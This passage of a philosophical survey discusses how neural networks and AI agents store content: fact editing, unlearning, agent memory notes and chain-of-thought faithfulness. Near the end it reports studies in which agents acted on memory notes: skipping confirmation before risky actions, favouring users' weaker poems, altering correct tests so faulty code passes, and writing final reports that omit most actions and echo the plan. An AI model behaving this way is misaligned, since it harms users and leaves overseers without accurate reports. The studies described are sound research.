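A later layer partly restored the disc that Li and colleagues had changed, but it need not have detected an error to do so. The layer also received activations that the edit had not touched, which still carried information about the original disc, and it could have restored the disc by combining its inputs as usual. Similarly, a new wheel count might overwrite a false number in the dead reckoner without the robot marking the old number as unreliable. If the layer had detected an error, we would expect it to treat the edited state differently afterwards. But when the researchers repeated the edit in later layers, the network stopped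 restoring the disc.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues come closer to testing the strong sense. They gave models examples labelled with the measured strength of the models' own internal states, then had them predict the strength in new cases. The models often did much better than chance, and a causal test also supported the conclusion that they can monitor these states. But reporting that a state is strong is different from detecting that it is false. A thermometer that also displays its battery level monitors one of its own states, but this does not help it detect a wrong temperature reading.

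A test of strong use would have to make an inner state false while giving the model evidence of the mistake. Researchers could edit a model's state to represent the wrong manufacturer, then have the model read a reliable document that named the right one. If the model only changed its answer, the document might have outweighed the edited state. If it also relied less on that state in later questions, and did so only when the state had proved wrong, it would be using the state as something that can be correct or incorrect.

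## Experiments on what a network's weights store

A network's weights persist after its activations are gone, so if a language model stores the capital of Poland between conversations, it must do so in its weights. Researchers have tried to find out whether the weights hold separate contents, each able to cause behaviour without the others, or whether every weight contributes a little to everything.

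### Sixteen sentences in 73 numbers

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, used a very small network to raise the question. They start from what they take to be the everyday view of belief, which they call propositional modularity. On this view, beliefs have content, help to cause actions and further beliefs, and are functionally discrete, so a person can gain, lose or act on one belief while the others stay the same. For example, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

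In another of their examples, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. If he concludes that the butler is lying, we assume there is a fact about whether he relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

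Their Network A judges whether sentences are true. It has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Every input unit connects to every hidden unit, and every hidden unit connects to the output unit, which makes 16 × 4 + 4 = 68 connections, each with its own weight. Each hidden unit and the output unit also has a bias, a fixed number that it adds to its total. Training therefore sets 68 + 5 = 73 numbers.

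Ramsey and colleagues trained the network on ten true sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", and six false ones, such as "Fish have legs". They encoded each sentence as 16 ones and zeros, with 11000011 for "Dogs" and 00001111 for "have fur". They stopped training when the network's output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one.

The network then correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", sentences it had never processed. The codes for dogs, cats and fish all differ from one another in exactly four of their eight digits, so the code for cats is no closer to the code for dogs than to the code for fish. The right answers about cats had to come from how training on the other sentences had changed the weights, so the network holds more than a list of 16 answers.

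No identifiable part of Network A stores "Dogs have fur", because many weights and biases contribute to each answer and each of them affects the answers to many sentences. Ramsey and colleagues also trained a Network B on the same 16 sentences plus "Fish have eggs". Many of its weights and biases differed from Network A's, and no identifiable part held the extra sentence. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether a particular stored proposition played a causal role in one of the network's answers. If Clouseau's memory worked like this, there would be no fact about whether he relied on what he remembered about the hotel or about the train.

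Their thesis is that if the best theory of human memory turns out to describe networks of this kind, then beliefs as people ordinarily conceive of them do not exist, just as phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things, does not exist. They took no position on whether human memory works this way. Someone who is certain that people have beliefs can accept this conditional and conclude that human memory is not like Network A.

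The comparison of the two networks is weaker evidence than it seems. Training usually starts from random values, so two networks trained on the same 16 sentences might also end up with quite different weights. A better test would keep one network and look for a small change to its weights that adds or removes a single sentence.

### Two facts in the same two weights

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, objects that the argument leaves out a step. It starts from the premise that no separate part of the network represents a given proposition, and concludes that the representation of that proposition causes nothing. This follows only if a state spread across a network cannot be a cause. Egan compares beliefs to the gene for sickle cell anaemia. Geneticists can say that the gene causes the disease even if the chemical structure that makes up the gene has no distinct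 role in the laws of biochemistry. She also cites a simple network by Forster and Saidel in which a researcher can add or delete one representation even though many parts of the network help encode it.

Superposition, in which a network uses the same weights to store many things, is a harder problem than spread-out storage. As Ramsey and colleagues themselves mention, a word processor may scatter the pieces of a sentence across a computer's memory, but someone who knew where the pieces were could still erase that sentence alone. *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism* (Stich, 1994) lists superposition among the features that the philosopher Andy Clark most admired in neural networks.

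But even complete superposition can leave stored facts separable. Suppose a network with two inputs and one output gives the number of legs an animal has. The code for a cat is (1, 1), the code for a bird is (1, −1), and the two weights are 3 and 1. The output is 3 + 1 = 4 for a cat and 3 − 1 = 2 for a bird, so both weights contribute to both answers. Yet the pair (3, 1) is the sum of (2, 2), which produces the answer for cats, and (1, −1), which produces the answer for birds. If an engineer subtracts (1, −1) from the weights, the network still gives 4 for a cat but gives 0 for a bird.

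It also makes sense to ask which stored fact was responsible for an answer in this network. When the input is the code for a cat, the bird component contributes 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0, so the answer comes entirely from the cat component. A defender of explanation by stored information can therefore say that a fact plays a causal role if the answer depends on its component, even though no weight belongs to that component alone.

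The example works because the two codes do not interfere and the network only adds. In Network A, however, the codes for the three animals all begin with 11, and the hidden units do more than add. So the example shows that superposition does not rule out separate causes, but it does not show that Network A has them. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that discovering a hidden, discrete way of storing propositions would seriously undermine their argument, though they thought it was up to their critics to show that one was likely.

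Others dispute what the everyday view of belief requires. Clark replied that people make no claim about inner mechanisms when they ordinarily talk about beliefs, so no discovery about mechanisms could prove them wrong. He added other requirements, including that anyone who has a concept must be able to judge that they have misapplied it. Stich answered that his cat probably cannot do this, yet many people in his family would still insist that the cat has beliefs. By then Stich thought that finding out what ordinary people assume would take experiments, and that philosophers, including himself, had been wrong to rely on reflection alone.

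The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the further objection that networks like A are too weak to explain even short-term memory and so show little about human minds. Language models are a better test because they can use what came earlier in a text and answer questions about a wide range of facts.

### Finding and changing one fact

Causal tracing is a method for finding which activations carry a fact while a language model answers. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", after which a model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. When they added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", the probability fell to 0.001. The researcher then reruns the noisy prompt, copying in the activations from the noise-free run for one token at a few neighbouring layers. Raising the probability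 to 0.462, for example, would restore half of what the noise removed, since (0.462 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) = 0.5. Repeating this for other tokens and layers shows where restoring activations raises the probability most.

Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced the method in 2022. They found large average effects in early and middle layers, which helped them choose where to change facts with an editing method called ROME. ROME treats part of a layer's weights as a memory like the one for legs. The activations for the subject, such as the Space Needle, serve as the code, and ROME adds a correction to the weights that changes the answer for that code while disturbing other answers as little as possible.

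Hase and colleagues tested whether the place where tracing locates a fact is also the best place to edit it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at several layers and tried to insert a false answer at the same layers, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. They scored each edit by dividing the increase in the false answer's probability by the largest increase possible. An edit that raised the probability of "Sweden" from 0.2 to 0.9 would score 0.7 / 0.8, or 87.5%.

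ROME scored 99% on average at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Tracing, however, located many of the facts outside the range of layers that researchers usually edited. At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful for facts with stronger tracing effects (a correlation of −0.13), and at most layers editing success and tracing effects were almost unrelated. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. When the researchers tried other editing methods, or erased or strengthened facts instead of replacing them, tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation.

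An edit can evidently override a fact without changing the weights that stored it. An engineer could do the same to the map-reading robot by leaving its floor plan alone and adding a routine that substitutes a new dock position whenever the robot reads the plan. The robot would drive to the new position, but this wouldn't show that the routine had stored the old one. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to. They stress that tracing may still correctly identify where activations carry the fact, since tracing and editing test different things.

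These experiments count against the idea that changing one proposition in a large network requires rebuilding the whole network. Researchers also check for side effects, such as whether a model edited to place Paris in another country still places Marseille in France. A successful edit shows that the weights can hold a separately adjustable answer, but not that ordinary training had stored the original fact in that form.

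### What follows from an edited fact

If an edit changes something like a belief, it should also change the model's answers to related questions, and sometimes it does. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes an edit that made a model locate the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. After another edit made it locate the tower in Berlin, the model mentioned the Brandenburg Gate as a sight on the way there.

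Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, uses this second result to argue that language models can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it. A system with tacit knowledge doesn't look up a stored statement, such as "Paris is the capital of France", but it does more than produce outputs that fit a rule, because some structure inside it corresponds to the rule and causes those outputs. Davies denied that complex neural networks could meet his conditions. Budding disagrees, and considers the evidence from editing convincing but preliminary.

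The evidence is weaker where edits fail to carry over to related prompts. Chalmers reports that after an edit moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a prompt such as "Rome has a tower called" did not lead to "the Eiffel Tower". Edits may also depend on particular words, so that "cheese" and its French equivalent, "fromage", behave as separate subjects. In 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues tested about 5,000 edits for their effects on implied facts. A model edited to treat Jack as Johnny's son, for instance, should also treat him as the brother of Johnny's daughter. The editing methods did not make such changes consistently, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

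The way models store facts may partly explain this. Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases but could name the celebrity from the parent in only 33%. If training often stores a fact in one direction only, an edit that works in one direction has changed everything that was stored. The stored content is then narrower than the sentence people use to describe it. It might be more accurate to say that the model stores what to answer when the Eiffel Tower comes up than that it stores the belief that the tower is in Paris.

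People also fail to draw obvious conclusions, as when Ben drives to the bridge even though he has read that it is closed. But Ben would probably see the problem if someone asked him about his route. Prompting an edited model to reason step by step would be a comparable test, because a model that wrote down the edited fact could then use it as a premise.

### Knowledge that comes back

Researchers can also use editing methods to try to remove a fact, changing the weights until the model gives the correct answer a low probability. But the weights may still hold the content. Mice that showed little fear after receiving an amnesia drug still froze when researchers activated the right cells, and a language model can similarly retain a fact after such an edit.

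Vaidehi Patil and colleagues showed in 2023 that facts "deleted" from GPT-J by editing its weights could often be recovered. They either read candidate answers off the activations in the model's middle layers or rephrased the question. When they allowed themselves a short list of guesses, the list included the deleted answer in up to 38% of cases. Where the first method succeeded, the edit had changed the model's final output, but earlier layers still computed the answer.

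A 2024 experiment by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger gave stronger evidence about the weights. They took models that had gone through unlearning, which is further training meant to remove specific knowledge, and retrained them on some of the removed facts. Then they tested the models on other removed facts that nobody could guess from the first set, such as the dates of unrelated events. The models recovered 88% of their accuracy from before unlearning. Since the retraining did not supply the missing answers, the weights must still have held them.

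A model that has unlearned a subject and one that never learned it may give equally poor answers at first, but they differ in how quickly further training can teach it to them. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text from which they had filtered out material relevant to biological weapons. These models resisted attempts to teach them the subject through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected by safeguards added after the main training.

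This is some of the best evidence from artificial networks for the storage claim. The content stays in the weights while it has no effect on the model's answers, and a little unrelated training makes it affect them again.

### Stored answers and stored procedures

A network's weights could store a large collection of ready-made answers. Yetman examines the view that language models are look-up tables, like the one that listed a robot's bets on the ramp. Such a table has no answer for an input it does not list. For example, a multiplication table that runs from 1 × 1 to 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12.

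Yetman argues that some behaviour of language models does not fit this picture. One example is Othello-GPT's success on games whose opening move was missing from its training. Another comes from a 2022 experiment in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave a language model 60 examples of numerical colour codes paired with names, all from one part of the colour range. They then tested it on codes from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the researchers paired codes and names at random.

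The model might have memorised standard colour codes from its training text. To check this, Patel and Pavlick shifted all the pairings systematically, so that each code got a new name but the relations among the colours stayed the same. The model did just as well, with a success rate of 36%. The altered pairs are unlikely to have appeared in its training text, so it must have used the relations among the colours. With a success rate this low, though, other methods may well have contributed too.

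A defender of look-up tables can allow approximate matches. A translation program might store the French word *chaton* under the letter pairs in "kitten" and retrieve it for the new word "kitty" because the two words share several pairs. Yetman replies that the stored letter pairs themselves represent features of the input, so approximate look-up is one form of representation rather than an alternative to it. This is a fair reply to the claim that the program contains no representations. But the letter pairs represent spelling, and nothing in the program has to represent kittens. A critic who calls language models look-up tables may mean only that they store shallow representations like these.

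Yetman accepts that models sometimes retrieve memorised text. Researchers cannot tell from behaviour alone which method a network uses, so they have to look inside it. This is easiest when the network's task is simple.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network trained to add numbers the way one adds hours on a clock, but with 113 hours instead of 12. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and they trained the network on about 30% of them. At first it got only the training sums right, as a look-up table would. After much more training, it also became almost perfect on the other sums.

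By then the network was treating numbers as angles. On an ordinary clock, 9 corresponds to 270° and 5 to 150°. Adding the angles gives 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, and 60° is 2 o'clock, the right answer for 9 + 5. The network does this with waves, using rules such as

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

and picks the answer whose angle best matches the sum. It uses several sets of angles at once, which makes neighbouring answers easier to tell apart. When the researchers removed the components that carried these angles, the network's performance collapsed.

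Some of this network's weights work like a small table that gives each of the 113 numbers its position on the circle. The rest store a procedure for combining two positions, but no part of the network contains the instruction "add the angles" for another part to read. The procedure guides behaviour without the system using it as stored content, as with the chess program that brings its queen out early.

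*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a theory of causation to say what it takes for a system to carry out a particular computation over representations. The basic idea is that each step of the proposed computation must match some state of the system, and changing that state must have the effect that changing the step would have. If someone replaced the angle for 9 with the angle for 10 while the clock network was adding 5, the answer should change from 2 to 3. A table with a separate entry for every pair of numbers has no state that stands for the 9 alone, so nobody could make this change to it.

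To answer factual questions, a network probably uses both information specific to the subject and general procedures, all stored in its weights. No general procedure could work out from the words "Eiffel Tower" that the tower is in Paris, so the weights have to hold something specific to it. Using that fact to suggest a flight requires procedures that also work for other places. Editing the city without changing those procedures can therefore affect travel advice, if the procedures use the edited fact.

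### Standing beliefs in the weights

Chalmers proposes that, roughly, a network's standing attitudes lie in its weights and its occurrent ones in its activations. By attitudes he means states such as believing, wanting or expecting that something is so. He would like researchers to build a "thought logging" system that lists an AI system's attitudes as it works, for example that it has the goal of winning a chess game and is 80% confident that a certain queen move will win. To avoid a dispute about whether machines have minds, he uses "attitudes" in a broad sense, in which even a thermostat can have the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees.

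Ramsey and colleagues had already considered a similar proposal. They pointed out that activations cannot be standing beliefs, because a pattern of activations disappears with the next input. Identifying the belief with a lasting disposition to produce the pattern solves this problem. But they objected that such dispositions are still not discrete, since the same weights underlie all of them. Nobody could say that Clouseau's disposition about the train was active while the one about the hotel was inactive.

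Egan had suggested the same division between weights and activations in 1995, and did not think it required discrete parts. Editing could make the dispute testable. A researcher could give a language model Clouseau's evidence, alter what it stores about the train, and see whether it still concludes that the butler is lying, then do the same for the hotel. If only the first edit changed the conclusion, the model would have relied on what it stores about the train. The results would be hard to interpret, though, if the edits overrode a fact in one wording but not in another.

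Another problem is the number of beliefs. Chalmers notes that anyone who believes that Paris is in France arguably also believes that Paris is in France or the moon is made of cheese, and any other claim could follow the "or". No set of weights could hold a separate entry for each of these beliefs. Most standing beliefs would have to be tacit, like people's belief that Ronald McDonald was never president, so the weights would contain the basis for a belief more often than the belief itself.

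Some apparent beliefs may not be stable enough to count as standing beliefs. If a model's answer to a question changes with the wording, Chalmers thinks the natural conclusion is that it makes different judgements at different times. He also points out that the methods for locating and editing facts do not yet extend to other attitudes. A model might store the sentence "the bridge is closed" as a belief, a goal or a supposition, and each would lead to very different behaviour.

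The division between weights and activations is also too simple for conversations. Suppose a user mentions a nut allergy at the start of a long exchange and asks for a cake recipe an hour later. During that hour, the allergy may not affect anything the model writes. The conversation's text and activations still hold it as stored content, although the model's weights have not changed.

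## AI agents that act on written notes

When a conversation ends, a language model no longer has access to what the user said, such as a remark about a nut allergy. To keep such facts, developers let the model save text in files and later put some of it back into the model's input. They do this most in language agents, programs that run a language model in a loop so it can take actions such as searching the web or editing code. These notes are the most literal kind of stored content, because anyone can open the files and read them.

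### A simulated town in 2023

In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) filled a small simulated town with 25 characters, all run by a version of ChatGPT. At each step, a program writes sentences describing what a character can perceive, such as "The refrigerator is empty", and adds them to that character's list of memories.

The list soon gets too long for the model's input, so the program gives each memory three scores. The recency score falls by 0.5% for every hour of game time since the program last retrieved the memory. For importance, the model rates the memory from 1 to 10, giving 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking someone on a date. Relevance measures how similar the memory is to the present situation. The program rescales each score to between 0 and 1 and adds the three together. Suppose a student is discussing a chemistry test. The memory of this morning's breakfast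 might score 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.1, and yesterday's advice from the teacher 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.8, so the program is more likely to include the advice in the model's input.

The model then writes what the character does next. Two or three times a day it also draws general conclusions from recent memories, and it plans each day in steps as short as five minutes. The program adds these conclusions and plans to the same list. Without a plan, a character called Klaus would eat lunch at 12, 12:30 and 1.

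The researchers gave one character, Isabella, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party. Over two game days the news reached 12 other characters, and five of them came. Four of the other seven expressed interest when asked but never planned to go.

A character called Tom had heard about the party and agreed to discuss an election with Isabella there. When the researchers asked him about the party, he was unsure whether there was one, but remembered that he had to discuss the election there, "if one is happening". Both memories were on his list, but the program had retrieved only the one about the election.

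### An agent in use in 2026

Agents that do real work go through much the same cycle. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a guide to a feature of its Claude models, describes an instruction that the system adds to the model's input. Under this instruction, Claude should check its memory directory before doing anything else, record its progress as it works, and assume that it could lose the text it is working from at any moment. Suppose a user wants help with a message from a customer. Claude requests a list of its files, finds one with customer service guidelines and requests its contents. The developer's application carries out each request and returns the text. Claude can then address the customer by first name, as the guidelines require.

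Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, also writes notes about a user's corrections and preferences. At the start of every conversation, the program loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever is less. Claude opens the more detailed files only when it needs them. Anthropic describes the notes as "context, not enforced configuration". If developers want something to happen every time, such as a test before each commit, they can write a hook. A hook is a command that the program runs at a fixed point, whatever the model decides.

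A hook works like the line of code in the chess program that brings out the queen. Cummins thought the program executes that line without representing it. A note is closer to what he required of a belief, because Claude can use it as a premise, combine it with other information, decide that it does not apply, or correct it.

*Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) gives a formula for agents of this kind. Slightly simplified, it is

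y ~ f_θ(x ⊕ ψ(M; q))

Here y is the agent's output, f is the language model with weights θ, x is the current situation, M is the stored text, and ψ(M; q) is the part of M the agent retrieves for a query q. ⊕ combines x with the retrieved text, usually by putting one after the other in the model's input. M affects y only through ψ, so a sentence the agent never retrieves has no effect on y. Researchers can change one stored sentence without changing the weights, and the change lasts until someone revises or deletes that sentence, as *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) points out. This makes notes much easier to experiment on than facts in a network's weights.

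### Beliefs and desires in a text file

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that most theories of belief and desire imply that agents like Isabella have both. They suggest that such an agent believes something if its memory contains a sentence to that effect, and desires something if its memory contains a sentence describing it as a goal.

On dispositional theories that do not mention feelings, wanting a party means being disposed to act in ways that would bring one about if one's beliefs were true. The agent Isabella acted in such ways when she invited guests, gathered materials and got help with the decorations. On theories like Dennett's, she wants a party if ascribing that desire makes sense of her behaviour, and without it her many conversations would seem to have little in common. For Fodor, beliefs and desires must be states that have content, help to cause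 behaviour and mostly obey everyday generalisations about belief and desire. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the agents' stored sentences meet all three conditions, and conclude that the agents' language of thought is English.

They accept that their view conflicts with some theories. On Schwitzgebel's theory, an agent without feelings would be a borderline case. A theory that requires a human-like inner organisation might exclude these agents altogether. Park and colleagues compared their characters to animated Disney characters and denied implying that they had genuine agency.

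The argument from Fodor's theory is strong, but it depends on the sentences' causal role, not on their being in English. A diary in a locked drawer also contains English sentences, and Tom's memory of the party affected his answer no more than that diary would have. A representationalist can say that Tom believed there was a party but failed to retrieve the belief, as Ben did when he drove to the closed bridge. A dispositionalist would find it harder to credit Tom with the belief, since he didn't affirm it when asked. The theories may therefore agree that an agent has beliefs but disagree about which ones.

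Such an agent also draws on more than its notes. One character described her neighbour, Adam Smith, as the author of *The Wealth of Nations*, though nothing in her experience of the town had suggested this. The detail evidently came from what the model's weights store about the eighteenth-century economist of the same name.

### From desires to wellbeing

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also argue that language agents may have wellbeing, that is, things can go better or worse for them. If wellbeing consists in getting what one wants, a successful party was good for Isabella. If it consists in goods such as knowledge and achievement, agents can apparently have some of these. If it consists in pleasure, the answer depends on what pleasure is. Agents probably lack pleasure if it is a distinctive feeling, but could have it if it consists in representing the world in certain ways and wanting it to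 be that way. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think their conclusion is likely enough to call for extreme caution, though they do not claim to have proved it.

The main objection is that nothing can be good or bad for a being that is not conscious. One reply is that it is an open question whether language agents are conscious, and that consciousness may not be necessary. In a thought experiment supporting this reply, a being behaves like a human but has no experiences. Giving it a single permanent experience of a plain white visual field would make it conscious, but it seems odd that its achievements would start to be good for it only then.

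In *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, Veit answers that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's view has stranger implications than the view they reject, and that sentience should remain a requirement for welfare. The white field does seem irrelevant, but perhaps only because it has nothing to do with what the being wants or achieves. Someone could still hold that a satisfied desire is good only for a being that can feel something about it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider such a requirement ad hoc.

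Another objection is that a novelist might give characters detailed beliefs and desires and work out what each would do, yet nobody thinks the characters have wellbeing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that such characters are like marionettes, whose every movement is explained by someone else's thoughts about that movement. This answer may not exclude the characters in the simulated town. To decide what a character does, the program prompts a language model for how that character should react, and it uses the same model for all 25 characters. If the model has thoughts about the characters, it somewhat resembles the novelist. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could reply that the model is part of each agent, as a brain is part of a person, but they would then need to explain how 25 agents can share the same model.

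### Changing or removing a note

It is easier to test whether notes guide behaviour than whether agents have wellbeing. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do a harmless task and write a note about it, then gave them a different task in a new session, with or without the note. In one experiment, users told agents to stop asking for confirmation during minor chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. A typical note recorded that the user did not want to confirm actions and ended "Just proceed." The later tasks, such as changing a payment system, had much higher stakes, and a simple check would have revealed a problem.

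| What the agent's note came from | What the researchers measured later | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user waiving confirmation for chores | Risky actions without the necessary check (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | Under 1% | 66–81% |
| A user wanting kindness after a painful event | Preferring the user's poem when it was the weaker of two (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 21% | 55% |
| A user harmed by uncritical feedback | Finding flaws in sound arguments (Claude Opus 4.7) | About 1% | 60% |
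| Repairing outdated software tests | Cheating on programming tasks whose tests contradict the specification (Claude Opus 4.8) | 29% | 74% |

The direction of the effects matters as much as their size. Notes about kindness made agents favour the user's poems, while notes about rigour made them favour the poems less. After writing notes about outdated tests, agents often altered correct tests that had caught a real fault. In 79% of the altered tests that no longer caught the fault, the agents had changed the expected result to match the faulty one, which was the same kind of repair that had been correct earlier. These changes make sense given the notes' content, so they are good evidence of use in the weak sense.

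In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found much less dependence on notes. They studied agents that store full records of earlier successes and short summaries of the lessons. They emptied the records, shuffled their steps or swapped in records of unrelated tasks. They garbled the summaries, replaced them with irrelevant ones or filled the space with symbols such as "%$#&". Across 13 language models and nine sets of tasks, changing the records usually made performance much worse, while changing the summaries often made little difference.

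One system stored only summaries. When the researchers removed them, the agent completed fewer tasks on websites, but replacing them with meaningless symbols did little harm and sometimes helped slightly. The summaries therefore affected behaviour without their content guiding it. On two sets of 100 factual questions, even changing the full records had little effect. With everything intact, the agent correctly answered 62 questions in the first set and 48 in the second. After the various changes, it answered 63 to 65 in the first and 43 to 47 in the second. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model's existing knowledge was enough without the records.

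The two studies seem to conflict, especially since Liang and colleagues found that an agent's own notes usually had more effect than full transcripts of the same sessions. But the summaries in Zhao and colleagues' study were often vague advice, whereas "Just proceed" settles the agent's next decision. The measurements also differ. An agent can follow different advice and still succeed, so its behaviour may change even when its success rate doesn't. Liang and colleagues counted the action the note should affect, which is a better test of whether the note guides behaviour.

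Tests that only compare agents with and without a memory system show less about whether the agents use the content of their notes. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents completed over 80% of a set of linked tasks with an active memory, but only about 45% when they relied on a long input instead. In Anthropic's test, performance rose by 39% when Claude had both the memory tool and a feature that clears old material from its input. The clearing feature alone raised performance by 29%, so removing text produced much of the benefit.

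### Plans that agents follow and abandon

A plan is a note about what to do next. In *From Plan to Action*, Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026) examined 21,120 runs of a programming agent, using four language models and eight variations of a plan. A standard plan helped the agent fix more faults, and repeating the plan from time to time made the agent depart from it less. The agent did worse with a poor plan than with no plan, which suggests that it did not ignore its plans. Without a plan, it fell back on routines from its training, which were often incomplete.

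A match between an agent's plan and its actions is weaker evidence that the plan guided them, because the agent might have done the same thing anyway. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares plans with logs from real programming sessions. It measures the difference as 1 − LCS/|P|, where |P| is the number of planned steps and LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that occurs in the same order in both. If an agent plans to read, edit and test but actually reads, tests and edits, the longest shared series has two steps, so the difference is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. In Quine's terms, this measures whether the plan fits the behaviour, not whether the plan guides it.

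In the same study, the agents' final reports to users mentioned only about one action in eleven across 5,851 sessions. The further the work departed from the plan, the more the report tended to resemble the plan. If an agent saved such a report as its progress log, it could act on a false record in the next session, much as the dead reckoner steers by a false vector after being lifted.

### Altering written reasoning

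Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Each line goes back into the model's input, so the reasoning can serve as a short-lived note. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) describes a simple test of whether it does, in which a researcher changes a step that ought to matter and checks whether the answer changes as it should.

Suppose a model is asked how many eggs are left from 3 boxes of 12 after 6 break. It writes "3 × 12 = 36" and then answers 30. A researcher changes 36 to 46 and lets the model continue from there. If it answers 40, it used the altered line. If it still answers 30 without comment, it probably worked from the question or had already computed the answer. If it corrects the 46 to 36, it has treated the line as something that can be wrong, which is use in the strong sense.

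In early experiments on Claude models, researchers cut the models' written reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that the results depend on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) explains why reasoning that leads logically to the answer may not have produced it. A model might take the answer from a hint in the question and write a plausible argument for it. The reasoning is necessary only if changing it changes the answer.

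*RFEval* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which researchers insert reasoning that points to a different conclusion. To pass, a model must change its reasoning or its answer in response, and its whole output must be consistent. A model that accepted the 46 and then answered 30 without explanation would fail.

Some reasoning steps influence a model's answer more than others. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts single steps in 100 correctly solved problems per task to find where in the reasoning a step has the most influence. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that when researchers stopped the model from drawing on particular earlier sentences, a few sentences had most of the influence on the answer. It also gives evidence that probes can read the final answer from the activations before the model has written it. Later sentences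 may therefore record a decision the model has already made, in which case changing them would have little effect.

### What a note leaves to its reader

Agents can also use stored notes in the strong sense, at least in a limited way, because they can correct or delete a note that turns out to be false. *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) describes a system that keeps old observations but leaves outdated ones out of answers about the present. If a user moves from Lyon to Lille, such an agent can keep the note about Lyon for questions about the past and ignore it when suggesting a local restaurant. But revising notes does not always help. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) finds that agents did better when they could keep records of individual episodes than when they had to repeatedly merge them into general lessons.

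Even an accurate note has no effect until an agent reads it, and the agent must work out where it applies. In a study by Liang and colleagues, a language model judged 93% of 599 notes to be broader than the user's instruction, but a note's breadth did not consistently predict how often the agent took unsafe actions. Full transcripts kept the original context, so an agent could see that the user had been talking about a minor chore. They still raised the rate of unsafe actions to between 10% and 60% in the two models the researchers tested most closely.

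A developer could add to the note that it covers only routine clean-ups, but the agent would still have to judge whether deleting an old customer database is one. A further note could define the term, but the agent would have to interpret that note too, and Ryle's regress would begin again. A language agent's ability to read and apply text, which comes from training and lies in the weights, stops the regress. Stored sentences therefore guide an agent only together with this ability. If the developer deletes the note about confirmation, the agent will probably go back to asking before it acts, but it will still tend to stretch instructions too far when it writes and reads the next note.
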